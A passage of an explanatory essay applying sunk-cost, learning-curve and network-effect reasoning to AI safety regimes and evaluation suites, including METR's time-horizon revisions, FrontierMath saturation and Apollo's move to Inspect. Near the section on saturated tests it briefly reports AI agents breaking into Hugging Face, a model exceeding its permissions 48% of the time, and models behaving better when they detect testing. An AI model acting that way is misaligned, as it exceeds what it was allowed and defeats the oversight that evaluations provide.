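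The argument also applies poorly to a regime that is already running, because three years in force do not bring a safety framework three years closer to completion. Its record of dangers caught and missed is relevant, but that record may be good or bad regardless of what the regime cost. When a project has gone well over budget, the overspending is often a sign that the estimate of the remaining cost is also too low.

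McAfee and his co-authors add that people with little time left may be right to stay with what they have, because they have fewer years to recover the cost of trying something new. The decision rule already allows for this through its horizon, T.

### A manager's reputation

Persisting with a project can be rational for a manager even when it is bad for the organisation. A board usually cannot observe how good a manager's judgment is, so it watches how the manager's decisions turn out. If the manager cancels a project, the board learns that one of those decisions turned out badly. Continuing the project postpones that discovery, perhaps until the manager has moved on, but the delay harms the organisation.

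In the two-suite example, an evaluator with four years to run gains $2m by switching. Suppose the executive who commissioned the old suite expects to lose a promotion worth $100,000 if it is scrapped. An executive who cares only about personal gain will defend the old suite. The executive's reasoning is sound, but the evaluator forgoes the $2m gain if it keeps the old suite.

Observers seem to reward persistence. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, asked 429 Americans to judge a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. People rated the executive higher for integrity and benevolence if the executive chose to finish the product rather than drop it. The difference in ratings of ability was smaller and not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 602 people could send part of a small bonus to someone they believed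 had made one of these choices. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Participants sent 60% of the bonus to those who had chosen to finish the product and 47% to those who had chosen to drop it.

Persisting may even improve a manager's reputation for competence. In a doctoral dissertation, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who did not. The ratings reversed when there had been no earlier investment, so people were responding to the past spending.

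One reply is that the observers may be right, and people who persist may be slightly more reliable partners. When Dorison and colleagues let 1,589 people make the choice themselves, those who chose to finish the inferior product later returned 35% of the money in the trust game, compared with 31% for those who dropped it. But the game measures generosity with money, which is different from the ability to judge whether a product, or a set of tests, still works. An organisation that wants reliable managers can also find them for less money than it would spend on their failed projects.

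It is less clear that managers persist to impress people. In the same experiment, participants were no more likely to finish the product when they knew that others would see their choice. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, by contrast, reports that people persisted more when a partner could see what they did, though the researchers had not predicted this. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so thoroughly that they follow them in private too.

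This defence explains why officials persist with a public safety regime, but it does not justify their doing so. A regulator's reputation can benefit the public, for instance if companies prepare for rules only when they expect the rules to last, but the public has no reason to accept weaker protection for the sake of an official's career.

### Philosophers on honouring sunk costs

Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), defended the habit of honouring sunk costs as a form of self-control. He imagined someone who believes it would be good to go to more plays and concerts, but who knows that on the evening itself staying at home will often seem more attractive. If this person hates to waste a ticket, buying tickets in advance gives them a motive to go when they are most tempted to stay at home. Someone who lost the habit would need another way to resist that temptation. The Ohio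 theatregoers who paid full price may have benefited in this way.

The problem with the habit is that it discourages people from quitting whether they are merely tempted to or have learned something that justifies it. Arkes and Blumer describe two friends with tickets to a football game, one of whom won a ticket while the other paid $12. When a blizzard begins, the friend with the free ticket decides the game is no longer worth it, but the other insists on going so as not to waste the money. Going out when merely tired may be good self-command, but a blizzard is a good reason to stay home, and having spent the $12 creates the same pressure to go in both cases.

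Organisations face something like Nozick's tired evening. A company that adopted a safety framework in a calm year may want to abandon it when a competitor is about to release a stronger model. Anything that makes the framework harder to drop could then be valuable. But the cost of writing the framework is a poor restraint, because it discourages improving the framework as much as weakening it. It may also fail to restrain the executives who feel the pressure, since they often didn't write the framework. A company can restrain itself more precisely, for example by requiring an independent board to approve any change that weakens a safeguard, while leaving staff free to strengthen it.

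*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that someone who is too optimistic about new projects, and always moves to the most promising one, may never finish anything. An attachment to old projects would partly correct this. Similarly, an evaluator that adopted every promising new suite might never use one long enough to understand its results. But the evaluator can correct its optimism directly, by lowering its estimates for untried suites, and it will still replace an old suite that has clearly stopped working.

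Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004) that people can reasonably care whether past sacrifices, especially those made by others, were in vain. That may depend on what happens later. Suppose a group of villagers gave up their savings to start a school and have since died. Their sacrifice will have been in vain unless their children complete the school. The children cannot change the past, but they have a reason to continue because they can still determine whether the sacrifice achieved anything.

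This reason grows with the size of the sacrifice, so it would count as a sunk-cost reason under the invariance test. Kelly would reply that such a reason need not be a mistake. Someone who cares about redeeming a sacrifice is pursuing an outcome that is still open, and standard decision theory does not rule out caring about such outcomes.

The best objection is that continuing redeems a sacrifice only if it achieves what the sacrifice was for, and it may instead add new losses. Arkes and Blumer recall that some Americans opposed ending the Vietnam War before total victory on the grounds that the lives already lost would have been wasted. Even if victory would have given those deaths a purpose, pursuing it put other people at risk, and they had their own claim not to die for the sake of earlier losses.

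Kelly's reason therefore applies to a public regime only in a limited way. People who campaign for a safety law after a relative has died usually want to prevent similar deaths, so replacing that law serves their purpose better if the new one would prevent more of them. Engineers who spent years on a suite of tests presumably wanted to detect dangerous models, and a better suite would detect more. The families or engineers may also be attached to the particular law or suite, and a legislature might recognize that with a name or a public acknowledgement. But it would be hard to justify a higher risk to everyone else for the sake of that attachment.

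In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), Ryan Doody defends treating past costs as a reason by appealing to how people appear to others. People need others to cooperate with them, and those others judge them by how coherent their conduct is over time. Someone who abandons a costly project reveals what Doody calls "diachronic misfortune", which is roughly a series of choices that turned out worse by the person's own standards than another series they could have chosen. This suggests poor foresight or unstable aims. It is reasonable to want to be easy to understand and to hide flaws that would make one a less attractive teammate. Finishing the project may allow a more flattering story, so a reasonable person may sometimes finish it because of what it has already cost.

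The trust experiments support Doody's assumption about how observers react. But he justifies persistence by its benefit to the person whose flaws stay hidden, and the observers might be better off knowing about those flaws. A teammate who can admit a mistake early may be more valuable than one who never appears to have made one. If many people persisted for Doody's reason, persistence would also stop being good evidence of foresight.

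A little concealment of this kind may be harmless in private life, but it defeats the purpose of a safety regime. When METR found that a modelling mistake had inflated its time horizons, it published the correction. If it had kept the old method to look consistent, its readers would have kept relying on figures that METR knew were wrong. Evaluators and regulators exist partly to report bad news, including about their own methods, so they have less claim than a private person to protect the story they tell about themselves. Breaking a promise that outsiders have relied on is different, and may be a real switching cost.

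### Changing who decides

If responsibility for a past choice makes people defend it, one remedy is to give the next decision to someone else. The most direct evidence comes from banks, which must decide when to admit that a borrower will not repay. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, banks tended to set aside more money for loan losses and to write off more bad loans. The new managers had not approved those loans and had less to lose by admitting that the loans had failed.

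They also stood to gain from writing off losses immediately, because a new manager can blame early losses on a predecessor, and clearing them out makes later results look better. So newcomers may overcorrect and write off too much. A new head of safety who wants to make a mark may likewise be too quick to replace a company's framework.

Other tests of the remedy have given weaker results. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested it in a working organisation because most earlier research had used students. They found only conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested it again in 2022 in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classes their result as mixed.

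A newcomer who knows what a project has cost may also be reluctant to waste the money. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to judge the radar-proof plane as another company's project, instead of imagining that they ran the company, the share in favour of finishing it fell from 85% to 64%. But when that company had spent nothing, only 2 of 37 were in favour. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* found that people persist more after a partner has put in effort, even if they have put in none themselves. A reviewer's file could therefore describe what the regime can do now and what it will cost from here, and leave out what it has cost so far. If past spending helps predict the remaining cost, as it may for an unfinished project, an engineer can make the forecast and give the reviewer only that.

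Another proposal keeps the same decision-maker but changes what they are held accountable for. Simonson and Staw (1992) reported that people escalated less when they had to account for how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) did not find this effect when they followed the original procedure closely, and then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists the replication as a failure. Asking officials to explain their reasoning may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it is not a proven way to reduce escalation.

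Safeguards can also change what people report. Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley studied one bank's attempt to control escalation in *Banking on Commitment* (2002). When a loan officer gave a borrower a poor enough risk rating, the bank monitored the loan more closely or passed it to someone else. Officers became reluctant to give the ratings that would trigger this. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* concludes that the policy still did more good than harm, but it would have worked better if officers had rated borrowers honestly.

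An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If the team that runs a safety framework must report when it has stopped working, and would lose control of the framework by doing so, the team has a reason to call the problems minor. A review does not depend on the team's report if it happens on a fixed date or starts when an outside measure, such as the share of a test suite's tasks that the best public models can pass, crosses a threshold.

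The reviewer should not have chosen the regime or owe a position to those who did. The reviewer also should not be someone who will build, sell or run the replacement, since that person would gain from finding fault. For a company's framework, the reviewer might be a board member who joined after its adoption; for a test suite, another evaluator with no rival suite to promote; and for a law, an audit office. The people who run the regime should still give evidence, because they know best which skills and records a change would destroy. They are more likely to be candid if admitting failure does not damage their careers. Dorison and colleagues recommend that organisations let people abandon a failing course without losing standing, and openly credit them for a sound comparison of costs and benefits, including one that leads to their own project being closed.

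## Skills and comparable records built up through use

The people who run a safety regime get better at it with practice, and each use adds a result to compare with earlier ones. Changing regimes can destroy some of this skill and some of these comparisons, so the decision rule counts both losses. But staff may be able to use most of their skill under the new regime, and a long series of scores is of little use once the best models pass nearly every task in the suite.

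### The learning curve

A learning curve is the fall in the cost of doing something as experience of doing it accumulates. In its usual form, the cost of the nth run is

Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵇ

where C₁ is the cost of the first run and b is a constant that reflects how fast people learn. Each time the number of runs doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage. If it falls by 20%, b is about 0.32.

The formula comes from aircraft factories. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* traces it to T. P. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that each new plane took less labour and material than the ones before. Engineers came to treat a 20% reduction per doubling as standard, although later research found that the rate varied between types of plane.

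Suppose the first run of an evaluator's old suite cost $100,000, and the cost per run falls by 20% each time the total number of runs doubles. After 64 runs, or six doublings, a run costs $100,000 × 0.8⁶, or about $26,000. If the staff had no relevant experience, the first run of a new suite would cost $60,000, so switching would more than double the cost of the next run. But if their experience is worth as much as 32 runs of the new suite, or five doublings, the next run would cost $60,000 × 0.8⁵, or about $20,000.

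The choice therefore depends on transferability, the share of the skill gained under the old regime that is still useful under the new one. The table shows its effect in this example.

| Transferability | Equivalent runs of the new suite | Cost of the next run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starts from nothing | $60,000 |
| 10% | 6.4 | $33,000 |
| 20% | 12.8 | $26,400 |
| 50% | 32 | $19,700 |
| 100% | 64 | $15,700 |

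The new suite costs the same to run as the old one if about 20% of the evaluator's skill carries over. If more carries over, the new suite is cheaper to run from the first day, and the evaluator's long experience is not a reason to reject it.

If nothing carries over, the new suite is cheaper to run from the 17th run onward. By then the evaluator has spent about $130,000 more than if it had kept the old suite, and this extra spending belongs in the switching cost, K. The evaluator recovers the money by about the 55th run, which may be too late. METR added a little over twenty models to its public results between March 2025 and May 2026. At that pace, 55 runs would take almost three years, far longer than its recent suites have lasted. An evaluator in that position would need better tests, rather than cheaper runs, to justify learning a new suite from scratch.

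METR's account of its own work suggests which skills carry over. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 attempts at tasks. It should take about a day, but in practice it takes much longer. Software breaks, and staff have to restart runs and find a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) that suits the model. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough budget and whether it cheated. Skill at spotting cheating is useful with almost any suite, but knowing how Vivaria tends to break is useful only with Vivaria.

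An evaluator can measure all this fairly cheaply. If it logs the staff hours for every run and plots them against the number of runs on logarithmic scales, the slope of the line is −b. To estimate transferability, it can have its own staff and a team of newcomers each try the new suite. Suppose the newcomers need $60,000 and the experienced staff $30,000. At this learning rate, it takes 8.6 runs to halve the cost, so the staff's experience with the old suite is worth 8.6 runs on the new one, or 13% of their 64 runs. A single trial gives only a rough estimate. Staff hours are a better measure than dollars because the price of running a model can change for reasons unrelated to skill.

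### Skill that fades

The formula assumes that experience only accumulates. Benkard tested this using Lockheed's figures for the labour that went into each L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984. At first the hours per plane followed a classic learning curve, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to another peak at the 181st plane, in March 1980.

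Benkard checked several explanations, including a strike in 1977 and the cost of changing the rate of production, and none accounted for the rise. What did was a model in which experience wears off:

Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here Eₜ is the stock of experience in month t, qₜ₋₁ is the number of planes built the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. This change cut the model's squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9. Benkard estimated δ at about 0.96, which means only 61% of the firm's experience survived a year.

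Individual workers may have forgotten little. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, so it laid people off and later had to train others. Its union contract also gave senior workers first claim on vacancies, and filling one could move people in as many as ten positions.

At the same rate of forgetting, an evaluator that stopped using its old suite for a year would keep 39 of its 64 runs' worth of experience. Its next run on that suite would cost about $31,000 instead of $26,000. Even with steady use, experience would eventually level off. At two runs a month, it would do so at 50 runs' worth, where the staff lose as much each month as they gain. A team that had used a suite at that rate for ten years would have hardly more usable skill than one that had used it for five.

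Evaluators may forget more slowly than aircraft makers, since much of what they learn goes into code and written procedures that stay when people leave. But *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) describes forgetting as important in a variety of industries and as a separate force that does not simply cancel learning. Anyone who defends a regime by citing its staff's experience should therefore be able to say who still works there and how often they use the skill.

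Benkard also measured how much experience transfers from one model to another. From 1978 Lockheed built a TriStar with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, in the same plants as the original. Only about 70% of the production tasks overlapped. Benkard treated this as an upper limit on how much experience would carry over to a completely different aircraft. In the two-suite example 70% would be ample, but a new suite may differ from the old one more than the two TriStar models differed from each other. Much of the experience probably carried over in METR's January 2026 revision, because METR kept 155 of its 170 tasks and the same scoring method, though it replaced the software.

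### Why the most skilled may never switch

An expert has more to lose from a change than a beginner. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models one person choosing between technologies. In the model, the person becomes more productive by learning how a technology works, but each technology limits how productive they can become, so in the long run productivity can grow only through switching. Every switch temporarily reduces their expertise, and a bigger technological leap reduces it more.

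A highly skilled person may rationally never switch and so stop improving, while a less skilled person who keeps switching may eventually overtake them.

Suppose an expert evaluator gets $3m of benefit a year from an old suite, while a beginner would get $1.5m in the first year and $3m in the second. A new suite is so different that the expert's experience doesn't help, and either of them would get $1.8m from it in the first year and $3.6m a year after that. Over two years the expert gets $6m by staying and $5.4m by switching, so the expert should stay. The beginner gets $4.5m from the old suite and $5.4m from the new one, so the beginner should choose the new one. In the second year the beginner then gets $3.6m, while the expert gets $3m.

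The expert is right to stay over a two-year horizon, but over four years switching would yield $12.6m and staying $12m. An organisation that reviews its regime every two years and never looks further ahead could have good reasons to reject every improvement and still end up far behind. Smaller changes would help because people would lose less skill with each one. A longer horizon would also help, if the new regime will last that long.

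Jovanovic and Nyarko also assume that the person who chooses receives all the benefits, which fits a safety regime badly. A leading evaluator that stays with a familiar suite saves itself a difficult year, but the governments and companies that rely on its results may miss a danger that a newer suite would have caught. Skilled staff who oppose a change may be right about how much their own work would suffer, but that harm is usually temporary, and they leave out the effects on others.

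### METR's change of suite

Staff can rebuild a skill by practising. They cannot always rebuild a comparison, and METR's change of suite in January 2026 shows why.

METR's record of time horizons runs from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the present. Its main use is to show how fast the horizon is growing. Kwa and colleagues (2025) created the original version, now called Time Horizon 1.0, by timing human experts on two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new shorter ones. METR took every task it added for Time Horizon 1.1 from HCAST. It removed or altered tasks mostly because they had confusing descriptions, contained scoring errors or were easy for a model to cheat on.

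The new suite gave more precise results for strong models. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one. The improvement was limited because METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

The table shows how the horizons changed for seven of the 14 models that METR rescored.

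| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. *METR Time Horizons*, a post for people who follow AI progress, called the faster estimates the most relevant news in the update. The models themselves had not changed, but METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The sets of models behind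 the two trends also differed somewhat, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The trend over the whole period hardly changed, with a doubling time of about 196 days in both versions. This is less reassuring than it seems, because METR had no new scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old scores in the new series. Both trend lines therefore start from the same three points, which pull them towards the same slope. Reusing the old scores is still defensible, because the weakest models' scores depend mostly on very short tasks, and both suites have 66 of those.

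A forecaster who needs the growth rate loses less from such a change than a company whose safety framework requires new safeguards at a particular horizon. If an error doubles every task's estimated length, every horizon also doubles and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

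Even on an unchanged suite, multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to fit a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain why GPT-4's estimated horizon changed so much. Its old and new horizons all lie in the flat stretch, where a small difference in success rates produces a large difference in the estimated horizon.

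### Separating new tasks from new software

METR had changed its tasks and its software together, so comparing old scores with new ones could not show which change had affected the scores. It therefore ran a bridging study, which applies an old and a new measure to the same subjects so that their results can be related. METR tested five models on the old tasks using both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those models on the new tasks, again using both. The table gives the horizons of those three models in minutes.

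| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, switching software changed no model's horizon by more than three minutes. The new tasks alone raised o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 116, and the new software then raised it to 119. This supports METR's conclusion that the software accounted for a small share of the changes.

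The apparent effect of the software depends on which tasks the model attempts. On the old tasks, Inspect lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78. The new software alone cut GPT-4o's horizon by about a third, as much as the new tasks alone did. The confidence intervals are wide, so chance could explain much of this. But when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR concluded that both models were somewhat sensitive to the prompts and tools around them. Only 3 individual tasks showed a significant difference between the two programs, about as many as chance would produce.

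The study took roughly eight evaluations that METR would not otherwise have needed: five on the old tasks with Inspect and three on the new tasks with Vivaria. Their cost belongs in K. METR's readers now know they can mostly ignore the change of software when they compare scores. Without the study, critics could have blamed any surprising result on Inspect, and METR would have had no good evidence to answer them.

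An evaluator planning a bridge study should choose models from across the range of ability, because a change can move the scores of weak and strong models in opposite directions, as it did here. A study that included only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have suggested that the new suite raised every model's score. The evaluator should also repeat some runs with nothing changed, to learn how much scores vary by chance.

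### Records that nobody can rebuild

A bridging study needs models that are still available, but AI companies withdraw old models, and outsiders cannot test them after that. METR preserved two comparisons by running o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on its new tasks before they were withdrawn, using its older evaluation software, Vivaria, because it had not finished moving to Inspect. An evaluator that expects to change its tests should do the same with any model it may later want as a reference point.

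Evaluators can sometimes reuse part of their old results. METR removed 15 of its original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, which left 115 that were the same in the old and new suites. A withdrawn model's successes and failures on those 115 tasks are still valid, provided the software makes little difference. Item-response theory, a method from educational testing, jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker, so it can place two models on one scale even if they attempted only some of the same tasks. Fithian used this method to recompute METR's horizons. The result for a withdrawn model would be less precise than a full retest, but much better than no result.

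This kind of repair depends on keeping old material, which costs little. METR has published its data for both versions and left Vivaria available as open-source software, although METR's *Vivaria* page recommends Inspect for new projects. Anyone who doubts the comparison can still rerun the old software on models that remain available. An evaluator that archives everything when it replaces a suite has a smaller switching cost than one that does not.

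Permanently losing a comparison matters most when a decision depends on it. For example, a regulator may need to know whether a new model is more dangerous than one it approved two years ago, but the older model is no longer available to test.

### When a test saturates

Keeping an evaluation suite preserves comparisons only while its scores still reflect differences between models. As the suite saturates, fewer tasks remain that some models pass and others fail, so a much better model may score no higher than its predecessor. The old scores remain accurate for the old models, but evaluators can no longer reliably place new models on the same scale, whether or not they keep the suite.

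METR reached this point within weeks of its January revision. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, found it very hard to distinguish levels of capability in that range.

METR's March note shows how fragile the 12-hour figure was. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to about 7 hours, largely because this removed strong results on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. In another check, METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's performance was now strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on a few easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached a 50% success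 rate at a longer task length.

The task lengths were also uncertain. METR estimated that 80% of its staff's guesses at task length were within a factor of four of the true value. Because the guesses were noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which would inflate the strongest models' time horizons.

METR's earlier suite was unreliable above 16 hours, and longer tasks were the obvious remedy. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, based on the suite that METR revised in November. Nobody could have established this with the earlier suite, so keeping it for continuity would have meant giving up the comparison people most wanted.

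Mathematics tests followed the same course. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 problems drawn from mathematicians' own research. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch had suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model. Epoch declared the test saturated, and OpenAI also described it that way in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Each problem is worth a little over two percentage points, so even a far better mathematician could beat Astra by only about one problem.

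Errors in a test also matter more as scores rise. Epoch had already audited FrontierMath that summer, after OpenAI found more mistakes than expected. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of problems across all levels. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 Tier 4 problems corrected and 7 removed. If the recorded answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the original version. That limit would hardly have mattered when the best model scored 5%, but it would have made the old test useless for comparing models in 2026.

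Epoch kept the old version of FrontierMath available and recalculated scores for only some notable models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. As with METR's revision, people who relied on particular scores had more to relearn than people who only wanted to know which models were ahead.

A harder test does not automatically continue the old record. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, introduce a successor made up of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. Of the five AI systems they tested, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%. There would be almost no data for linking Tier 4 scores to scores on this test, because models that do very well on Tier 4 still solve almost none of the new problems. The newsletter Understanding AI says there is no obvious way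 to compare scores across different benchmarks. METR tries to provide one by using human working time as a common unit, but this also requires models that pass some tasks and fail others in both suites. The best time to link two tests is therefore while models can still improve on the old one, even though replacing it seems least urgent then.

Tests of misbehaviour are a partial exception, since a perfect score on them is the goal. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Repeating the test on later models is worthwhile even if the result is always zero, because a rise would be a warning. However, a run of zeros is weaker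 evidence of safety than it appears because, as METR notes, AI systems typically know when someone is testing them and can behave better as a result. An evaluator that keeps such a test for its record would therefore also need newer tests that models are less likely to recognise.

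## The value of using what others use

An evaluator's skills and records come from its own work, but a regime also has coordination value, which is the benefit that comes from others using it too. For example, an evaluator that uses popular software can hire staff who already know it and exchange tests with other users. An evaluator that gives up a shared tool may lose this benefit, and the loss is then part of its switching cost. How much it loses depends on who else leaves.

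### Ten evaluators and two tools

Suppose ten evaluators all use tool A, and each gains 1 from every other evaluator that uses the same tool, so each gets 9 from sharing A. Tool B is better than A by 5, regardless of who else uses it, and costs 2 to adopt.

An evaluator that switches to B alone gains 5 but loses 2 by switching and 9 because it no longer shares a tool with the other nine, for a net loss of 6. If all ten switch, they still share a tool, so each has a net gain of 3. The table shows what one evaluator gets from each tool, depending on how many of the other nine already use B.

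| Others using B | Stay with A | Move to B | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | −6 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| 9 | 0 | 12 | +12 |

Each departure makes A less valuable and B more valuable, which raises the gain from moving by 2. Once four evaluators have moved, the other six should follow.

Coordination value is therefore a good reason for a lone evaluator to stay, but not for ten evaluators who can move together. If they have to switch one at a time, B must be better than A by more than 11 to make up for the 9 in lost sharing and the 2 for adoption. If they can move as a group, any advantage above 2 is enough. Farrell and Klemperer mention former Intel chief Andy Grove's rule of thumb that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better".

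A half-finished move can be worse than having everyone on either tool. If five evaluators move and five stay, each mover is 2 worse off than at the start and each of the others is 5 worse off, a total loss of 35. In this example the remaining five would soon follow, but real users sometimes stay divided. Farrell and Klemperer call this "splintering". In one of their examples, people were slow to adopt 56K modems while two equally good but incompatible standards competed. An international standards body then issued a third, and users converged on it.

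In the model, every other user is worth the same. A real evaluator probably gains a lot from a few partners and almost nothing from the rest. To estimate that value, it can list what it received from other users over the past year, such as tests it imported, faults they fixed and results they checked. It can then estimate what each would have cost to do alone. It should also ask which of those partners would move to the new regime too.

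### Why everyone may wait

In the 1980s, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner used the term "excess inertia" for cases in which users stay with an old standard even though they would be better off as a group if they switched.

Their 1985 model, which Farrell and Klemperer summarise, suggests that this problem does not arise when users want the same thing and know it. Suppose the ten evaluators choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices. Anyone who chooses after four others have moved to B should follow them, because B then yields at least 7 and A at most 5. The fourth mover can foresee this and expect 12 from B once everyone has joined. The third can foresee what the fourth will do, and so on back to the first evaluator, who can move safely because the rest will follow.

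Farrell and Klemperer find this argument fairly convincing for two users but much less so for many. It requires everyone to see every earlier choice, know what the others want and trust them to reason several steps ahead.

A little doubt about whether the others will follow is enough to stop an evaluator from switching first. Suppose the first evaluator thinks that the others will either all follow or all stay. It gains 3 if they follow and loses 6 if they stay, so it should switch only if it thinks the chance that they follow is above two-thirds. If all ten evaluators prefer B, but each sees only a 60% chance that the others would follow, each expects to lose 0.6 by switching first, so none of them switches or learns that the others were willing.

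Even evaluators who are sure the rest will follow may prefer not to go first. Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that when a change must be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary cost of incompatibility. Suppose the benefits in the ten-evaluator example are yearly, the adoption cost is paid once, and everyone else follows the first mover after a year. Over three years the first mover gains 4 and each of the others gains 7, so every evaluator would rather let another go first. Farrell and Saloner later compared such users to penguins that want to dive for fish but don't want to go first, because the first one into the water is the most exposed to predators.

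A group can also move too readily, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum". If eight of the ten evaluators move to B, each gains 1. But if the other two cannot leave A, perhaps because a contract names it, they lose 8 each. The eight gain 8 in total and the two lose 16, a net loss that counting the users in favour of the change would not show.

### Getting a group to move

The simplest remedy is for each evaluator to announce that it will move if at least seven others make the same promise. If eight move, each gains 1, so an evaluator risks nothing by signing. Farrell and Klemperer note that such conditional contracts look promising in theory but people seem to use them little.

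Talking works less well when people agree to share a tool but disagree about which one. Each side may hold out, hoping the other will give in. Delays can be especially long when a standards body needs nearly everyone's consent. Farrell and Klemperer cite data from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, that link more commercial involvement to slower agreement. Competition law can also discourage talk. Radio stations were slow to adopt AM stereo partly because they feared that openly agreeing on one of several rival systems would break antitrust law, and the federal regulator did not choose for them. Rival AI companies might hesitate for the same reason.

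A large user can get others to switch without an agreement. Suppose one of the ten is a government institute, and sharing a tool with it is worth 6 to each of the others because it supplies so many tests. Once the institute adopts B, another evaluator would get 9 from following it, even if nobody else did, and 8 from staying with the rest. Everyone should therefore follow, and the institute can foresee this before it adopts B.

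A converter that lets B run tests written for A reduces the first mover's loss, because an evaluator that switches alone keeps some of the benefit of sharing with A's users. In the example, it must keep more than two-thirds of that benefit for switching alone to be worthwhile. An evaluator can also run both tools for a while, which costs more but lets it share with both groups.

### Apollo Research adopts Inspect

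Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, moved to Inspect before METR did and explained why in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. Apollo had spent about a year developing its own lightweight test software and had run tens of thousands of samples with it.

Apollo saw several advantages in a shared, open-source tool. Evaluators could work together on common problems, such as building secure sandboxes, which are closed environments where an AI agent can act without affecting anything outside. They could also share tests more easily. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its own tests for partners who used other software. Teams that knew the same system would find it easier to compare methods and code. Apollo also believed the field needed good tools that anyone could use.

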